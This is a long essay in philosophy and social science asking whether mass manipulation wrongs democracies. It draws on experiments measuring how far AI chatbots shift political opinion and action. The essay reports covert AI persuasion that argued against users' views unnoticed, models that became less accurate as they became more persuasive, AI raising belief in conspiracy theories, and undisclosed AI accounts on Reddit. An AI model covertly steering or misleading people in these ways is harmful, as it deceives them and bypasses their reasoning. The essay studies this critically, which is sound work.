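# Manipulation at Scale as a Wrong to Societies and Democracies

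## What manipulation is, and what it would mean to wrong a society

Manipulation is influence that exploits or bypasses a person's reasoning. It includes private tactics, such as guilt trips and peer pressure, and political ones. A standard American example of the latter is the 1964 "Daisy" advertisement, in which a small child counts a daisy's petals just before a nuclear explosion and a voiceover hints that presidential candidate Barry Goldwater would start a nuclear war.

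Philosophers have mostly studied manipulation between individuals. An advertiser, a government or a company that runs a social network can reach millions of people, but may change only a few of their minds. The philosopher Michael Klenk, in Cardiff University's *Unpacking Manipulation for the Digital Age* (2024), argues that the internet has given this power to far more people and organisations than before, with fewer gatekeepers. Data that predict how an audience will react add to the power, as does software that writes and distributes the messages. Klenk also concedes that the measured effect of personal targeting is disputed and, if anything, small.

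Critics of large-scale influence often say that it wrongs a society, or a democracy, as well as the people whose minds it changes. Whether they are right depends on what manipulation is and who can be its victim.

### Manipulation and its neighbours

The political scientist Robert Dahl defined power in 1957 as A's ability to get B to do something that B would not otherwise do. Noggle (2021) points out in *Manipulation in Politics* that several very different things fit that description. Rational persuasion gives people reasons that they can inspect and reject. Coercion changes their options. A robber who demands your money or your life leaves you able to reason well about two terrible alternatives. Manipulation usually leaves the options alone and interferes with how a person chooses among them.

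Deception, or intentionally causing a false belief, only partly overlaps with manipulation. Someone who lies to a voter to win a vote is normally manipulating the voter. But the Daisy advertisement contained no obvious falsehood, and a child who nags her parents for ice cream deceives nobody. Manipulation is also not the only objectionable kind of influence, since a person can wrong you with perfectly good arguments, for instance by continuing to press them after being asked to stop. Noggle distinguishes situational manipulation, such as redrawing electoral districts to favour one party, which gets the manipulator his way without changing anybody's mind. Manipulating opinion is psychological manipulation, and the rival definitions mostly concern that kind.

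The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) sorts these definitions into families. On one view, a manipulator gets around the target's rational deliberation, for example by influencing him unnoticed. On another, he works through the target's reasoning and exploits or plants a flaw in it, such as a false belief or a fear out of proportion to the danger. Klenk defends an indifference account, on which a manipulator influences others without caring whether his method reveals good reasons to them. Some philosophers treat some manipulation as pressure that stops short of coercion, and a minority doubt that any definition will capture everything people call manipulation. The definitions classify some cases differently. The Daisy advertisement hid very little, so it is hard to count as manipulation if manipulation must be covert, and much easier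 if manipulation must play on an exaggerated fear.

Few philosophers think manipulating a person is always wrong, all things considered. The encyclopedia's example is an interrogator who manipulates a captured terrorist into revealing where a bomb is. The common view is that there is a presumption against manipulation. Harm explains only part of this presumption, because manipulation sometimes benefits its target. If a friend uses a guilt trip to keep a woman from going back to an abusive partner, he may have done the right thing on balance, but it would still have been better to keep her away by other means. So philosophers also appeal to autonomy, or to the idea that a manipulator operates a person like a device. Benn and Lazar (2021) argue in *What's Wrong with Automated Influence* that a manipulator wrongs someone by subverting their will and, in doing so, placing himself above them.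 Sophie Gibert instead holds that wrongful manipulation is wrong only because it infringes some other right.

All this relies on a distinction between harms, which set back someone's interests, and wrongs, which breach a duty to someone. The runner-up in a fair competition for a job is harmed but not wronged. In Benn and Lazar's example of the reverse, someone cuts off a little of your hair while you sleep, to bring a real benefit to others, and you never find out. You are hardly worse off, but you have been wronged, because it was your hair and nobody asked you. The distinction matters for mass influence, which often affects any one person about as little as the haircut does.

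### Manipulation aimed at nobody in particular

Thomas Christiano's *Algorithms, Manipulation, and Democracy* (2022) starts with manipulation between two people and adapts that account to electorates. Christiano doubts that anyone will find necessary and sufficient conditions for manipulation, and offers only a sufficient one. A wrongfully manipulates B when A steers B toward a belief or an action through flawed reasoning, and A knows that this works because B does not see the flaw or cannot repair it. The condition also requires that their purposes conflict, so that without the flaw B would have gone in a direction that A does not want. The flaw can be a premise that A knows to be false, a hasty inference such as guilt by association, or an emotion like fear or anger that interferes with thinking.

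This definition concerns one person's knowledge and motives in dealing with another, and Christiano thinks it suits democratic theory badly because a campaign isn't aimed at any particular B. He therefore introduces what he calls objective manipulation, in which a person or group starts a process that influences minds by exploiting flaws in the recipients' rational capacities. Some recipients change their minds and end up with a poorer grasp of the reasons, and the manipulator intends or at least welcomes this. The process is impersonal, in that it goes out to many people and succeeds with only some. It is also probabilistic, in that the chance of success with any one recipient may be very low, but the effort is still worth making if what Christiano calls the "harvest" is large enough. The people who succumb must also not be responsible for succumbing, so the definition excludes someone who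 had every means of seeing through a message and was simply reckless.

Christiano's arithmetic for the harvest comes from online shopping, and from a fairly benign case. If a recommendation raises the chance that you buy something by a tenth of one percent, you will never notice the difference. Over 10 million similar shoppers it produces 10,000 purchases. (Christiano prints the probability as .001 percent, which would give only 100; the sum works if he meant a probability of .001.)

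It follows from the definition that whether a message manipulates someone depends partly on how that person responds to it. Christiano's example is a pension scheme that enrols workers unless they opt out. Some workers stay in because they want a pension, and others leave because they firmly do not want one. The scheme manipulates only those who stay in out of inertia, and it mostly does not wrong them, since they would choose the pension if they thought it over. Similarly, a political message may manipulate one reader but have no effect on a well-informed reader who throws it away.

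The condition about responsibility is the most open to argument. Most citizens have little time or money to spend on politics, and Christiano thinks nobody can fairly blame them for everything they fail to learn. He traces part of the problem to working life, using a two-group model in which employers pick up political knowledge on the job and employees do not. He grants, though, that some people willingly leave themselves open to a rousing appeal. If that happens across a whole society, he thinks it damages public debate but does not threaten political equality, meaning equal shares of power over collective decisions. It makes sense for him to exclude these people because political equality is his subject, but someone worried about the quality of public debate has no obvious reason to do so.

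In explaining why supporters of democracy should object to manipulation, Christiano first considers the manipulated person, who loses some of her ability to reach conclusions she can justify to herself and ends up with someone else's aims in place of her own. He adds that manipulation can also prevent citizens from appreciating one another's interests, which is a different kind of loss because it is hard to say whose it is.

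### Interactional and structural criticism

Benn and Lazar draw this distinction for the use of AI to collect people's data and then target them with interventions meant to shape their behaviour, including online advertising, recommendations and newsfeed ranking. They call criticism interactional when it concerns what dealings between particular agents directly do to individuals. Such criticism rests entirely on "self-authenticating" claims, which are facts about a person that can by themselves give other people duties. Their model is the campaign to abolish slavery, since enslaved people's claims did not depend on how many others supported them.

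Structural criticism concerns the arrangement that all the dealings produce together, including who ends up with power and knowledge. It also covers cumulative effects that are slight for each person but matter at scale.

Their discussion of privacy shows that one can occur without the other. A company can train a model to predict something sensitive, such as a person's sexuality, from data that look harmless, and data from as little as a fifth of the population may be enough. Once that many people have agreed to share their data, your own refusal hardly protects you. It is difficult to find any single agreement that wrongs you, yet the company can now infer a great deal about everybody, and no individual could have prevented it.

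Benn and Lazar then raise the main difficulty for the view that mass manipulation wrongs people. They hold that individuals have no self-authenticating claim to a particular distribution of power, knowledge or resources, or to one cumulative outcome over another. You can complain in your own right if someone tampers with your body, but not in the same way if your society has distributed knowledge badly, because its members have to decide that distribution together. Persuading other people is therefore part of the value of trying to change it, as it is for those who campaign for a nation's self-determination, whereas for abolitionists persuasion was only a means to ending slavery.

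Some structural criticisms, however, concern goods that individuals can claim. Benn and Lazar argue that targeted advertising gives companies a reason to record everything, and that constant recording invades each person's claim to some space free from observation. The criticism is structural because the harm comes from the arrangement as a whole, but each person affected has an ordinary individual complaint.

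Christiano seems to reject their main point. He holds that each person has a right to take part as an equal in collective decisions, and a right to the conditions that let her understand what is at stake in them. These are individual claims about how a society distributes power and knowledge. One might reduce the conflict by saying that a claim to fair terms of participation is not a claim to a particular distribution. That may work for knowledge, but it works less well for power, since equal shares are a fairly particular distribution.

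### Four readings of the claim

Suppose a city of 300,000 voters is about to hold a referendum on selling its public water company. A firm that hopes to buy the company sends 200,000 of them private messages that appear to come from neighbours. Parents read that the tap water is making children ill. Pensioners read that their bills will double unless the sale goes through. The firm knows these claims are false. It picks each message using data about what frightens the recipient, and words it so that an ordinary reader has no practical way to check it. One recipient in a hundred switches from voting against the sale to voting for it. The sale passes by 3,000 votes. If those 2,000 people had not switched, it would have failed by 1,000. Months later a former employee tells a newspaper what the firm did.

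The case meets all of Christiano's conditions, and most people would say that the firm wronged the city. They could mean four different things by that.

On the individual reading, "the city" is shorthand for a large number of people. The firm wronged each of the 2,000 people whose votes it changed, and perhaps also the other 198,000 recipients, whose votes it tried to change. The whole wrong is the sum of these complaints, and scale makes it worse only in the way that a thousand thefts are worse than one. Someone whose vote was changed still has a complaint even if they benefit from the sale, because people can be wronged without being harmed. The 100,000 voters who received no messages have no complaint, even those who spent months campaigning against the sale and lost because of the messages.

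On the shared-good reading, those people are wronged too. Residents rely on things that none of them could have alone, such as a vote that reflects what the voters think, or the habit of taking a neighbour's message at face value. The firm damaged both. Any resident can therefore complain in her own name whether or not a message reached her, just as any villager can complain about a person who fouls the common well. The victims are still individuals, wronged through damage to something they share. Christiano's right to participate as an equal would support this reading. Benn and Lazar's denial makes it harder to defend, because a resident seems to need a claim to the condition of the shared thing. They do write that everyone has a weighty public interest in living in a society capable of democratic deliberation, but even a weighty interest in something does not by itself give a person a claim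 to it.

On the collective reading, the victim is the city itself. The decision about the water company belonged to the demos, the body of people entitled to govern themselves together, and the firm took some of it away. A list of what the firm did to each of the 300,000 voters would leave out what it did to them as a body. The possible remedies suggest this too, since each resident can accept an apology for herself, but none can forgive the firm on the city's behalf, and only the city can hold the vote again. Benn and Lazar use similar language when they say that self-determining political communities have "robust presumptive rights" over how to divide the gains from their members' data. Whether a group can hold rights beyond those of its members has long been disputed.

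The remaining possibility is that the result is bad but wrongs nobody. The city has sold a company that it would otherwise have kept, and neighbours have stopped trusting one another's messages. On this no-victim reading, those are real losses, but no one, individually or collectively, had a claim to a well-informed electorate or to a certain level of trust. The firm may have wronged the people it lied to, but on this reading the damage to society is not a further wrong with its own victim. A city can still forbid covert campaigning to prevent that damage. Benn and Lazar's view that free and equal societies are good in themselves, apart from what they do for each member, also fits this reading, because something can be valuable without being owed to anybody.

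The readings can overlap, and a person who says that manipulation wrongs democracy may have two of them in mind. They differ most clearly if the campaign fails, so that the messages moved nobody and the story never came out. On the individual reading, the recipients still have a complaint about the attempt, though presumably a weaker one. On the no-victim reading, there is nothing left to regret. A defender of the shared-good reading has to explain what the firm damaged, since the vote was accurate and the neighbours trust each other as much as before. On the collective reading, whether the firm wronged the people depends on whether their right to decide their own affairs forbids all interference or only interference that works. A defender of this reading could argue that the firm still did wrong, just as a trespasser who takes nothing has still trespassed.

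## How far AI systems shift political opinion, in experiments and in use

In the water company case, one recipient in a hundred changed sides. Researchers have measured how often an AI system manages something like that, mostly in paid online experiments, and campaigns tried it on real voters in the US midterm elections of November 2026. The two sets of figures are far apart. It helps to write down what goes into the total:

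population shift = people reached × share who engage × effect per person × share that lasts

The second factor is the proportion of people reached who read the message or hold the conversation. The third is the average change among those who do, compared with similar people who did not. If that change is measured as the chance of switching sides, the formula gives the number of people who switch. Experiments are good at measuring the third factor but provide very little information about the second, because the researchers pay everyone to engage.

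### What one conversation does

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiment, by researchers from several universities and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI. In it, 76,977 UK adults each talked with one of 19 language models instructed to move them towards a set position on one of 707 political issues. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Participants rated their agreement with statements on a 0 to 100 scale before and after, and the researchers compared them with a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

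A model told simply to be as persuasive as it could moved people by 8.3 points. A conversation with GPT-4o moved people 41 percent further than a 200-word message by the same model, and for GPT-4.5 the difference was 52 percent. A month later, between 36 and 42 percent of GPT-4o's effect remained.

The researchers also varied how the models argued. Instructing the models to supply facts and evidence worked best, raising the effect to 10.6 points. Moral reframing, which presents a policy in terms of the listener's values, did worse than the plain instruction, and so did imitating "deep canvassing", in which a canvasser encourages people to talk about their experiences. Telling the model about the person it was talking to added less than half a point, which supports Klenk's doubts about personal targeting. But the methods that made the models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

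Training affected persuasiveness more than model size did. The researchers built a second model to predict which of at least a dozen draft replies would change someone's mind most, and used it to choose the reply. This raised the opinion shift produced by a small open model that can run on a laptop from about 6 points to about 9, level with a version of GPT-4o. So developers don't need the largest models to reach this level of persuasion.

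Argyle and co-authors (2025) found that AI messages changed attitudes and support for candidates, but that neither interaction nor tailoring added much to the effect of a single generic message. The British result in favour of conversation comes from a far larger sample, though it may also depend on letting the models present many facts.

Chatbots shift voters' opinions of candidates less than their opinions of policies, at least in the United States. Hause Lin and colleagues ran experiments before national elections in three countries and published them in *Nature* in December 2025. Smithsonian magazine's *Can chatting with an AI bot shift our political beliefs?* describes the American experiment, in which roughly 2,300 voters rated Donald Trump or Kamala Harris on a 100-point scale and explained why. The researchers passed these explanations to a chatbot, which then argued for one of the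 two candidates. *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, reports that about six minutes with the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris. That is around four times the average effect of the advertisements that researchers tested in 2016 and 2020.

The effects in Canada and Poland reached 10 points. In Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025), an AFP report, David Rand, a senior author of the research, says that about one in ten respondents in Canada and Poland switched their stated choice, as did about one in 25 in the United States. A third of the American effect remained after a month. Rand cautioned that "voting intentions aren't the same as actual votes". The participants came from online gig-work platforms and knew in advance that they would be talking to an AI.

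Advertisements are a weak comparison, however, because most of them have little effect. In June 2026, a second group led from Oxford and the AI Security Institute compared AI systems with several kinds of human persuader over 18,978 text conversations (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*). Laypeople picked at random moved opinion by 4.7 points. The best performers from a tournament of 1,154 laypeople moved it by 7.2 points, and 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, moved it by 8.3. The debaters had chosen the issues, been paid to research them for about eight hours, and could win up to £1,000. The AI still beat them by 4.6 points, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 3.1 to 6.1.

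The researchers then coached 43 of the debaters with a tool that showed them what the AI would have said at each point in their old conversations. The debaters improved slightly, by an amount that could be chance, and remained 4.1 points behind the AI. The gap closed only when the researchers limited the AI to roughly human length and speed. Without those limits, it wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters needed about 95 seconds to write 54. The AI's advantage seems to come from how much relevant material it can show someone in a few minutes, which matters only if the person reads it.

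In the last experiment, the AI raised more than three times as much real money for Save the Children as professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm. But the canvassers were working by text, which suits the AI, so the study doesn't show how the AI would compare with canvassers going door to door.

Persuasiveness also varies between models. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested seven systems on 19,145 people and found that, overall, the systems were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive and xAI's Grok the least.

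### From opinion to action

Elections depend on what people do, and shifts in attitude predict that poorly. *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested, with 14,779 UK adults, whether a conversation with an AI could get people to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and democratic reform. To sign, people had to go to a separate website and enter their name and email address. Those who had the persuasive conversation were 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign than a control group in the first study, and 19.7 points more likely in the second.

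The versions of the AI that changed attitudes most were not the ones that collected the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and conversation type and 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies, and neither differs reliably from zero. A moderate link could easily have gone undetected with so few data points, but a second result supports the same conclusion. Instructing the AI to supply information was among the best strategies for changing attitudes and the worst of the eight for getting signatures.

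Part of the explanation is that attitudes shifted mainly among people who did not already support the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who did. An AI can therefore change a political result by getting supporters to act without changing anyone's opinion, and a study that measures only opinion will miss this effect. The experiment is limited because its participants were paid for their attention and because signing a petition takes much less effort than voting.

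### The 2026 midterms

CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes how campaigns used the technology before the November 2026 vote. A campaign gives a vendor its speeches, press releases and website, and a chatbot then texts voters, asks what they care about and in some cases tries to change their minds. One Democratic firm, Vector Political, sent over 3 million messages, which led to over 35,000 conversations, or about 1.2 per hundred messages. One of its partners said it had trained the AI to "deep canvass", the approach that did worse than a plain instruction in the UK study. Another vendor's chatbot discusses only what the campaign has loaded into it, which makes embarrassing errors less likely but may also deny it the many facts that made AI persuasive in the laboratory.

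Tadepalli (2026) makes the sceptic's case in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* In one campaign he cites, 1.7 percent of targeted voters answered the chatbot, and 10 to 20 percent of those stayed in the conversation for an hour or more, which is at most about three in every thousand targeted. Campaigns also spent at least $187 million on advertisements made with AI. Republicans accounted for about 90 percent of that spending but did badly, and polls in key races underestimated Democrats by around four points. Tadepalli argues that if AI messages had been winning voters over late in the campaign, the polls should have underestimated Republicans instead.

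The response rates are the strongest evidence here. The election results are weaker evidence, because nobody knows how Republicans would have done without the advertisements, and polls miss for many reasons. An advertisement made with AI also cannot answer a voter's objection, which is what the experiments suggest matters. The results do count against a large swing towards whichever party spends most on AI, but they don't rule out a small one.

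### Eight weeks of covert argument

A controlled experiment in everyday use is better evidence of how far AI shifts political opinion than an election result. Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. For eight weeks, the first group used a custom chatbot that covertly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second used an unmodified chatbot, and the third used the unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

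The covert chatbot shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's views are spread), and the single open conversation shifted them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, these shifts correspond to 1 and 21 percentage points. Kalla, who also co-wrote the comparison of seven models, concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot cannot force its users into an openly persuasive conversation.

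Kalla's summary gives no confidence intervals for these estimates, but the sample size allows a rough calculation. If the three groups were equal in size, a comparison between two of them would have a margin of error of about 0.085 standard deviations, or perhaps 0.05 after adjusting for what people thought beforehand. So the covert effect could be zero or two or three times the estimate, but it could not plausibly be near 0.36.

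The average could be this small for two reasons. Either the subject seldom came up, so most people hardly encountered the arguments, or it came up often and the arguments had little effect when slipped into a conversation about something else. A company that wanted to persuade its users covertly could fix the first problem by raising the subject more often, though users would then be more likely to notice. The open conversation also had an advantage in the comparison, because it came at the end of the study and its effect had presumably had little time to fade.

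### The formula, worked twice

The table assumes a campaign that reaches a million voters. The effect per person comes from the American result in *Nature*, where about one participant in 25 switched. The table also assumes that a third of those switches last a month, as a third of the shift in attitudes did. The laboratory column assumes that everybody engages, as paid participants do. The field column uses the response to Vector Political's texts.

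| | Laboratory figures | Field figures |
|---|---|---|
| People reached | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Share who engage | 1 | 0.0117 |
| Effect per person | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Share that lasts a month | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Votes shifted | about 13,300 | about 160 |

The laboratory figure for votes changed is 1.3 percent of the voters reached, enough to decide a close election, while the field figure is less than 0.02 percent. At the field rate, the firm in the water company case would have changed about 30 votes among its 200,000 recipients and lost the referendum.

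The field column takes its last two factors from laboratory experiments, because nobody has published a controlled measurement of how AI text messages affected votes in 2026. The share of voters who engage is also uncertain, because Vector Political counted messages and some voters probably received several. If the share is the 1.7 percent that Tadepalli cites, the total rises to about 230. But people who reply to a candidate's text may already lean toward that candidate, in which case the messages would not gain their votes.

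Kalla's experiment fits the formula differently. People in the covert group were using a chatbot anyway, so the 1-point shift already accounts for how often the subject came up and for any fading during the eight weeks. At that rate, 10,000 people in a million would change their answer on the policy question. Open conversations with all million would change 210,000 answers, but hardly anyone would agree to have one. The two methods would change the same number of answers if just under 5 percent agreed, and campaign texts get a response from 1 or 2 percent of recipients.

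So a covert chatbot with a large user base could shift opinion more in total than an open one that has to ask for people's time, even though its effect on each person is tiny. This depends on Kalla's estimate being right, and the true figure could be zero. It also depends on reach that very few organisations have. CITP Blog's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) notes that estimates of how many American adults have used AI for election information range from 8 to 40 percent, depending on how the question is asked. Whether thousands of such small shifts would add up to a wrong is a separate question.

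### Why the laboratory and the field diverge

Most of the gap in the table comes from the difficulty of getting people's attention. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) argues that being persuasive is the easy part and getting someone's attention is the difficult one. It reports an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that, once the price of reaching people is included, persuading one voter costs $48 to $75 with an AI chatbot, compared with $100 by traditional campaign methods. The AI's side of a conversation costs very little, so most of the $48 to $75 must be going on finding people who will listen.

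This could change if the persuasion came from an assistant that people already consult every day, because the company behind it would not have to buy their attention as a campaign does.

The second difference is that participants in an experiment hear from only one side. The control group usually chats about a neutral subject such as travel, so the experiment measures the effect of an unanswered argument. In an election the other side answers, and it can use the same tools. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of what an answer can do. In the study, AI systems argued for or against conspiracy theories with 3,996 Americans who were unsure about them. The AI could substantially raise belief as well as lower it, but a later correction reversed the increase.

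The effects of two campaigns with equally good chatbots might therefore cancel out in the vote count. That would keep one side from buying the result, but many voters could still have been manipulated in each direction. The protection fails in local contests and obscure referendums, where only one side may have the money or interest to campaign.

Consent is harder to measure. People in these experiments have agreed to talk politics with a machine, and most have no particular reason to suspect it of partisanship, whereas a voter who gets a text on a candidate's behalf at least knows that the sender wants something. In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) point out that most research relies on enforced exposure, as these experiments do, and leaves aside whether people regard AI outreach as legitimate.

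That knowledge may make people considerably harder to persuade. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, showed some of their 3,208 participants a short warning that language models can be instructed to persuade and may present information selectively. The warning cut the change in political attitudes by 48 percent. Telling people which way the AI would argue made no further difference. If a campaign text makes voters equally wary, the 160 votes in the table would fall to about 80.

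### Persuasion or manipulation

The size of a shift does not show whether manipulation caused it. A 10-point average change might come from reasons that participants weighed and accepted, or from falsehoods they could not check. Simon treats the experimental results as persuasion rather than manipulation. The UK study partly supports that, because most of the persuasive effect came from facts and evidence. But accuracy fell as persuasiveness rose. A false statistic looks like a reason, and someone with nine minutes and no way to look it up can hardly check it. Using one is close to Christiano's central case of manipulation if the persuader knows it is false and relies on the listener not finding out.

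Participants' own impressions are a poor guide to whether an AI misled them. Those whom the AI had argued into a conspiracy theory rated it as more informative and more collaborative than did those it had argued out of one, and they came away trusting AI more. Researchers can instead restrict what the AI may do and measure how much less it persuades. When Costello and colleagues told the models to use only accurate information, the models became far less able to promote conspiracy theories, so most of that ability had come from misleading people.

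*Just the Facts*, a November 2026 experiment on using AI to reduce conspiracy beliefs, found that telling participants the AI would try to persuade them did not detectably weaken its effect, but stopping it from using evidence and argument did. This pattern looks like rational persuasion.

Political attitudes fall somewhere in between, since a warning halved the effect there. The lost half may not all be manipulation, because a warning can make people discount good arguments as well as alert them to one-sided ones, and the design cannot separate the two. Orchinik and Rand suggest that warnings may work differently on factual beliefs than on political attitudes. *What is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?* (2026) makes the more general point that random assignment identifies the effect of being assigned to a kind of conversation but not, without further assumptions, the effect of what the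 AI then said. A researcher therefore cannot simply pick out the manipulative sentences afterwards and attribute part of the shift to them.

The petition experiments give more cause for concern. Several of the strategies that got more signatures than plain information give people few reasons to sign. One plays on anticipated regret, and another gets small commitments before asking for larger ones. The differences between strategies were modest, and reminding a sympathetic person to act on her own convictions is often harmless. Still, optimising an AI to get people to act would reward it less for informing them than optimising it to change their opinions would.

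In field evidence, by contrast, response rates and election results show roughly how much influence there was but very little about how it worked. Kalla's experiment is the exception because the chatbot concealed what it was doing. On accounts that define manipulation as hidden influence, the experiment's estimate of 0.034 measures manipulation directly, even if every argument the chatbot made was sound. Other accounts require a flaw in the target's reasoning, and on those the estimate measures manipulation only to the extent that the arguments exploited such a flaw.

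Experiments of this kind are hard to run properly because they involve covertly influencing people without their consent, which is the practice under suspicion. Researchers at the University of Zurich tested AI-written comments on a Reddit debating forum without the users' permission. The project ended early amid protests, and *How Far Did They Go?* (2026) analyses the persuasive tactics of the project's undisclosed AI accounts.

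## Whether many small influences add up to a wrong

If Kalla's estimate is right, a covertly persuasive chatbot with ten million users could change 100,000 answers to a policy question, yet almost every user could truthfully say it had hardly affected her. Since the 1970s, philosophers have debated acts that barely affect each person but have a large total effect, though most of their examples concern torture, pollution or food.

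Small influences can accumulate in three ways, as the water company referendum and two variations on it show. In the original case, the firm's messages changed the mind of one recipient in a hundred and had no effect on the rest, so each recipient ran a small risk of a large change. In the second version, the messages make every recipient about one point keener on the sale, on a 100-point scale, so one firm influences many people slightly. In the third, there is no firm, but two hundred local businesses and pressure groups each send every voter one misleading message about the water, too weak to matter by itself, so many senders each influence the same people slightly.

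Researchers cannot easily tell from an experiment whether an influence pushed everyone slightly or had a small chance of changing each person's mind, since an average shift of one point fits both. The two also have similar effects on an election, because a slight push changes only the votes of people who were nearly undecided. But different people have a complaint in each case. If everyone moved a little, nobody lost much, whereas if one in a hundred of 200,000 people changed sides, 2,000 people lost something substantial and the rest lost nothing.

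### Beans, switches and sets of acts

Jonathan Glover gave the best-known early example in 1975, and Futility Closet's *Bean Counting* (2013) retells it. Bandits raid a village, and each eats one villager's lunch. A week later they have qualms about doing it again, until they notice that each lunch has 100 beans and that nobody would miss a single bean. So each bandit takes one bean from every plate, and they leave "pleased to have done no harm", although the villagers are as hungry as they were the week before.

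Pomona College's course notes *Ethical Theory Spring 2021* (2021) explain Glover's answer, the Principle of Divisibility. When people notice a harm only after enough of it has built up, the principle counts each contribution as its fraction of the whole harm instead of as zero. A bandit who takes one bean from each of 100 lunches, each containing 100 beans, has therefore done as much harm as if he had stolen one whole lunch.

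Dividing responsibility by each group's share of the effect works fairly well for attitudes, because they change by degrees. If two hundred groups together make a town afraid of its tap water, it seems fair to hold each responsible for a two-hundredth of the fear. The method works badly for votes, because a group that changed ten votes in a referendum decided by 5,000 did not cause a five-hundredth of the result. The result would have been the same without it.

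Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) shows a general problem with dividing a result among the people who contributed to it. Four people standing on a platform can raise a lift and save a hundred miners. If a fifth joins them, each one's equal share is twenty lives, although the fifth has saved nobody and could have saved ten other people elsewhere.

Parfit considers the harm that sets of acts do together instead of assigning each person a share of it. In his example, two gunmen shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet would have killed him. Neither gunman made a difference, given what the other did, but both acted wrongly because together they killed him. An act that harms nobody can therefore be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people.

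In Derek Parfit's case of the Harmless Torturers, a thousand torturers each turn a switch a thousand times on their own victim's machine. The victim cannot feel the difference any single turn makes, but by the end of the day he is in severe pain. The torturers then change their method, so that each presses a button that turns the switch once on all thousand machines. The victims suffer exactly as before, though no torturer has made anyone's pain perceptibly worse. Parfit holds that each torturer acts just as wrongly under the new method, because he knows that he belongs to a group whose acts together inflict great suffering.

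A manipulator working alone is like a torturer under the old method, who cannot excuse each turn of the switch separately because he made them all. The firm in the water company case likewise cannot excuse itself by asking which of its 200,000 messages did the damage, because it chose them together for their joint effect and needed nobody else's help. One agent who slightly influences many people is therefore the easiest to condemn, because there is no need to explain how responsibility passes from a group to its members.

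Parfit's Single Torturer complicates this. A lone torturer presses a button once, adding an imperceptible amount to the pain of each of a thousand people who are already in fairly severe pain from natural causes. Parfit is inclined to call this wrong but knows many people who disagree, so having one agent and many victims does not settle whether an act is wrong. An election differs because slight changes of opinion feed into a count that produces one result for everybody, whereas each torture victim's extra pain stays in his own body. Someone who made ten million people imperceptibly gloomier about politics, without affecting any decision, would be much closer to the Single Torturer.

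The two hundred groups are harder to condemn for the town's fear. Any of them can say that the town would have been just as frightened without its message. Each Harmless Torturer could say the same about his victim's pain, but under Parfit's principle someone acts wrongly only if he knows what the group's acts do together and believes that enough others will join in. Professional campaigners usually know this, but a resident who forwards an alarming post to her sister probably doesn't.

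It is also unclear who belongs to the group that does the harm. Parfit defines it as the smallest group whose members could have prevented the harm by all acting differently. Without "smallest", the group could include Fred Astaire, since the murdered man would also have lived if Astaire and the two gunmen had all acted differently. But if any hundred and fifty of the two hundred messages would have been enough to frighten the town, there is no single smallest group. Parfit raises the same problem with an overcrowded rescue platform. Political senders also often work against each other. When half of them exaggerate the dangers of selling and half the dangers of not selling, the result of the vote may be the same as it would have been without them.

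*When is inefficacy objectionable* (2020), a post on the philosopher Richard Chappell's blog, *Philosophy, et cetera*, raises a further objection. If everyone else is certain to cause the harm whatever I do, my refusal to take part achieves nothing, and the fault lies with them. That is plausible for someone deciding whether to give up a small, harmless pleasure. It doesn't excuse a campaigner who lies because everyone else is lying, since he still wrongs the people he lies to, though he may escape blame for the state of the whole town.

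### Expected effects

In *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011), Shelly Kagan tries to condemn such acts without appealing to groups, as part of a defense of consequentialism, the view that only results make acts right or wrong. In his main example, a butcher orders another crate of 25 chickens each time he has sold 25. Most purchases change nothing. But for a customer who knows only this much, there is a 1 in 25 chance that buying a chicken leads the butcher to order an extra crate. The expected harm of buying one chicken is therefore one chicken's suffering, just as it would be if the butcher reordered after every sale.

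Elections work in the same way, and Parfit had already calculated the expected effect of a vote in an American presidential election. He used an estimate that a single vote in a large marginal state has a one in a hundred million chance of deciding the result. The result affects the whole population, which he took to be 200 million, so the expected effect of one vote is twice the average American's stake in the outcome. If a manipulator makes 10,000 people in such a state switch sides, each switch moves the margin by two votes, so the manipulator has about a 1 in 5,000 chance of deciding who governs 200 million people, assuming the odds per vote stay roughly constant.

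The method is less good at explaining why this is wrong. Kagan accepts that if someone reliable told him that his purchase could not trigger an order, he would no longer object to buying the chicken. Mark Budolfson's *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism* (2018) argues that the appeal to expected consequences fails. Philosophy, et cetera's *Nefsky on Tiny Chances and Tiny Differences* (2020) reports that Julia Nefsky uses his point that people may know about buffers in a supply chain, and so may have good reason to think that they are nowhere near the threshold. Campaigns can learn much the same thing from opinion polls. In a seat that one party holds by thirty points, fooling 10,000 voters has almost no chance of mattering. Kagan's reasoning would imply that manipulating voters there is hardly wrong, but that sending the same messages in a marginal seat is wrong. That seems right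 about the danger to the result, but the voters in the two seats have been fooled in the same way.

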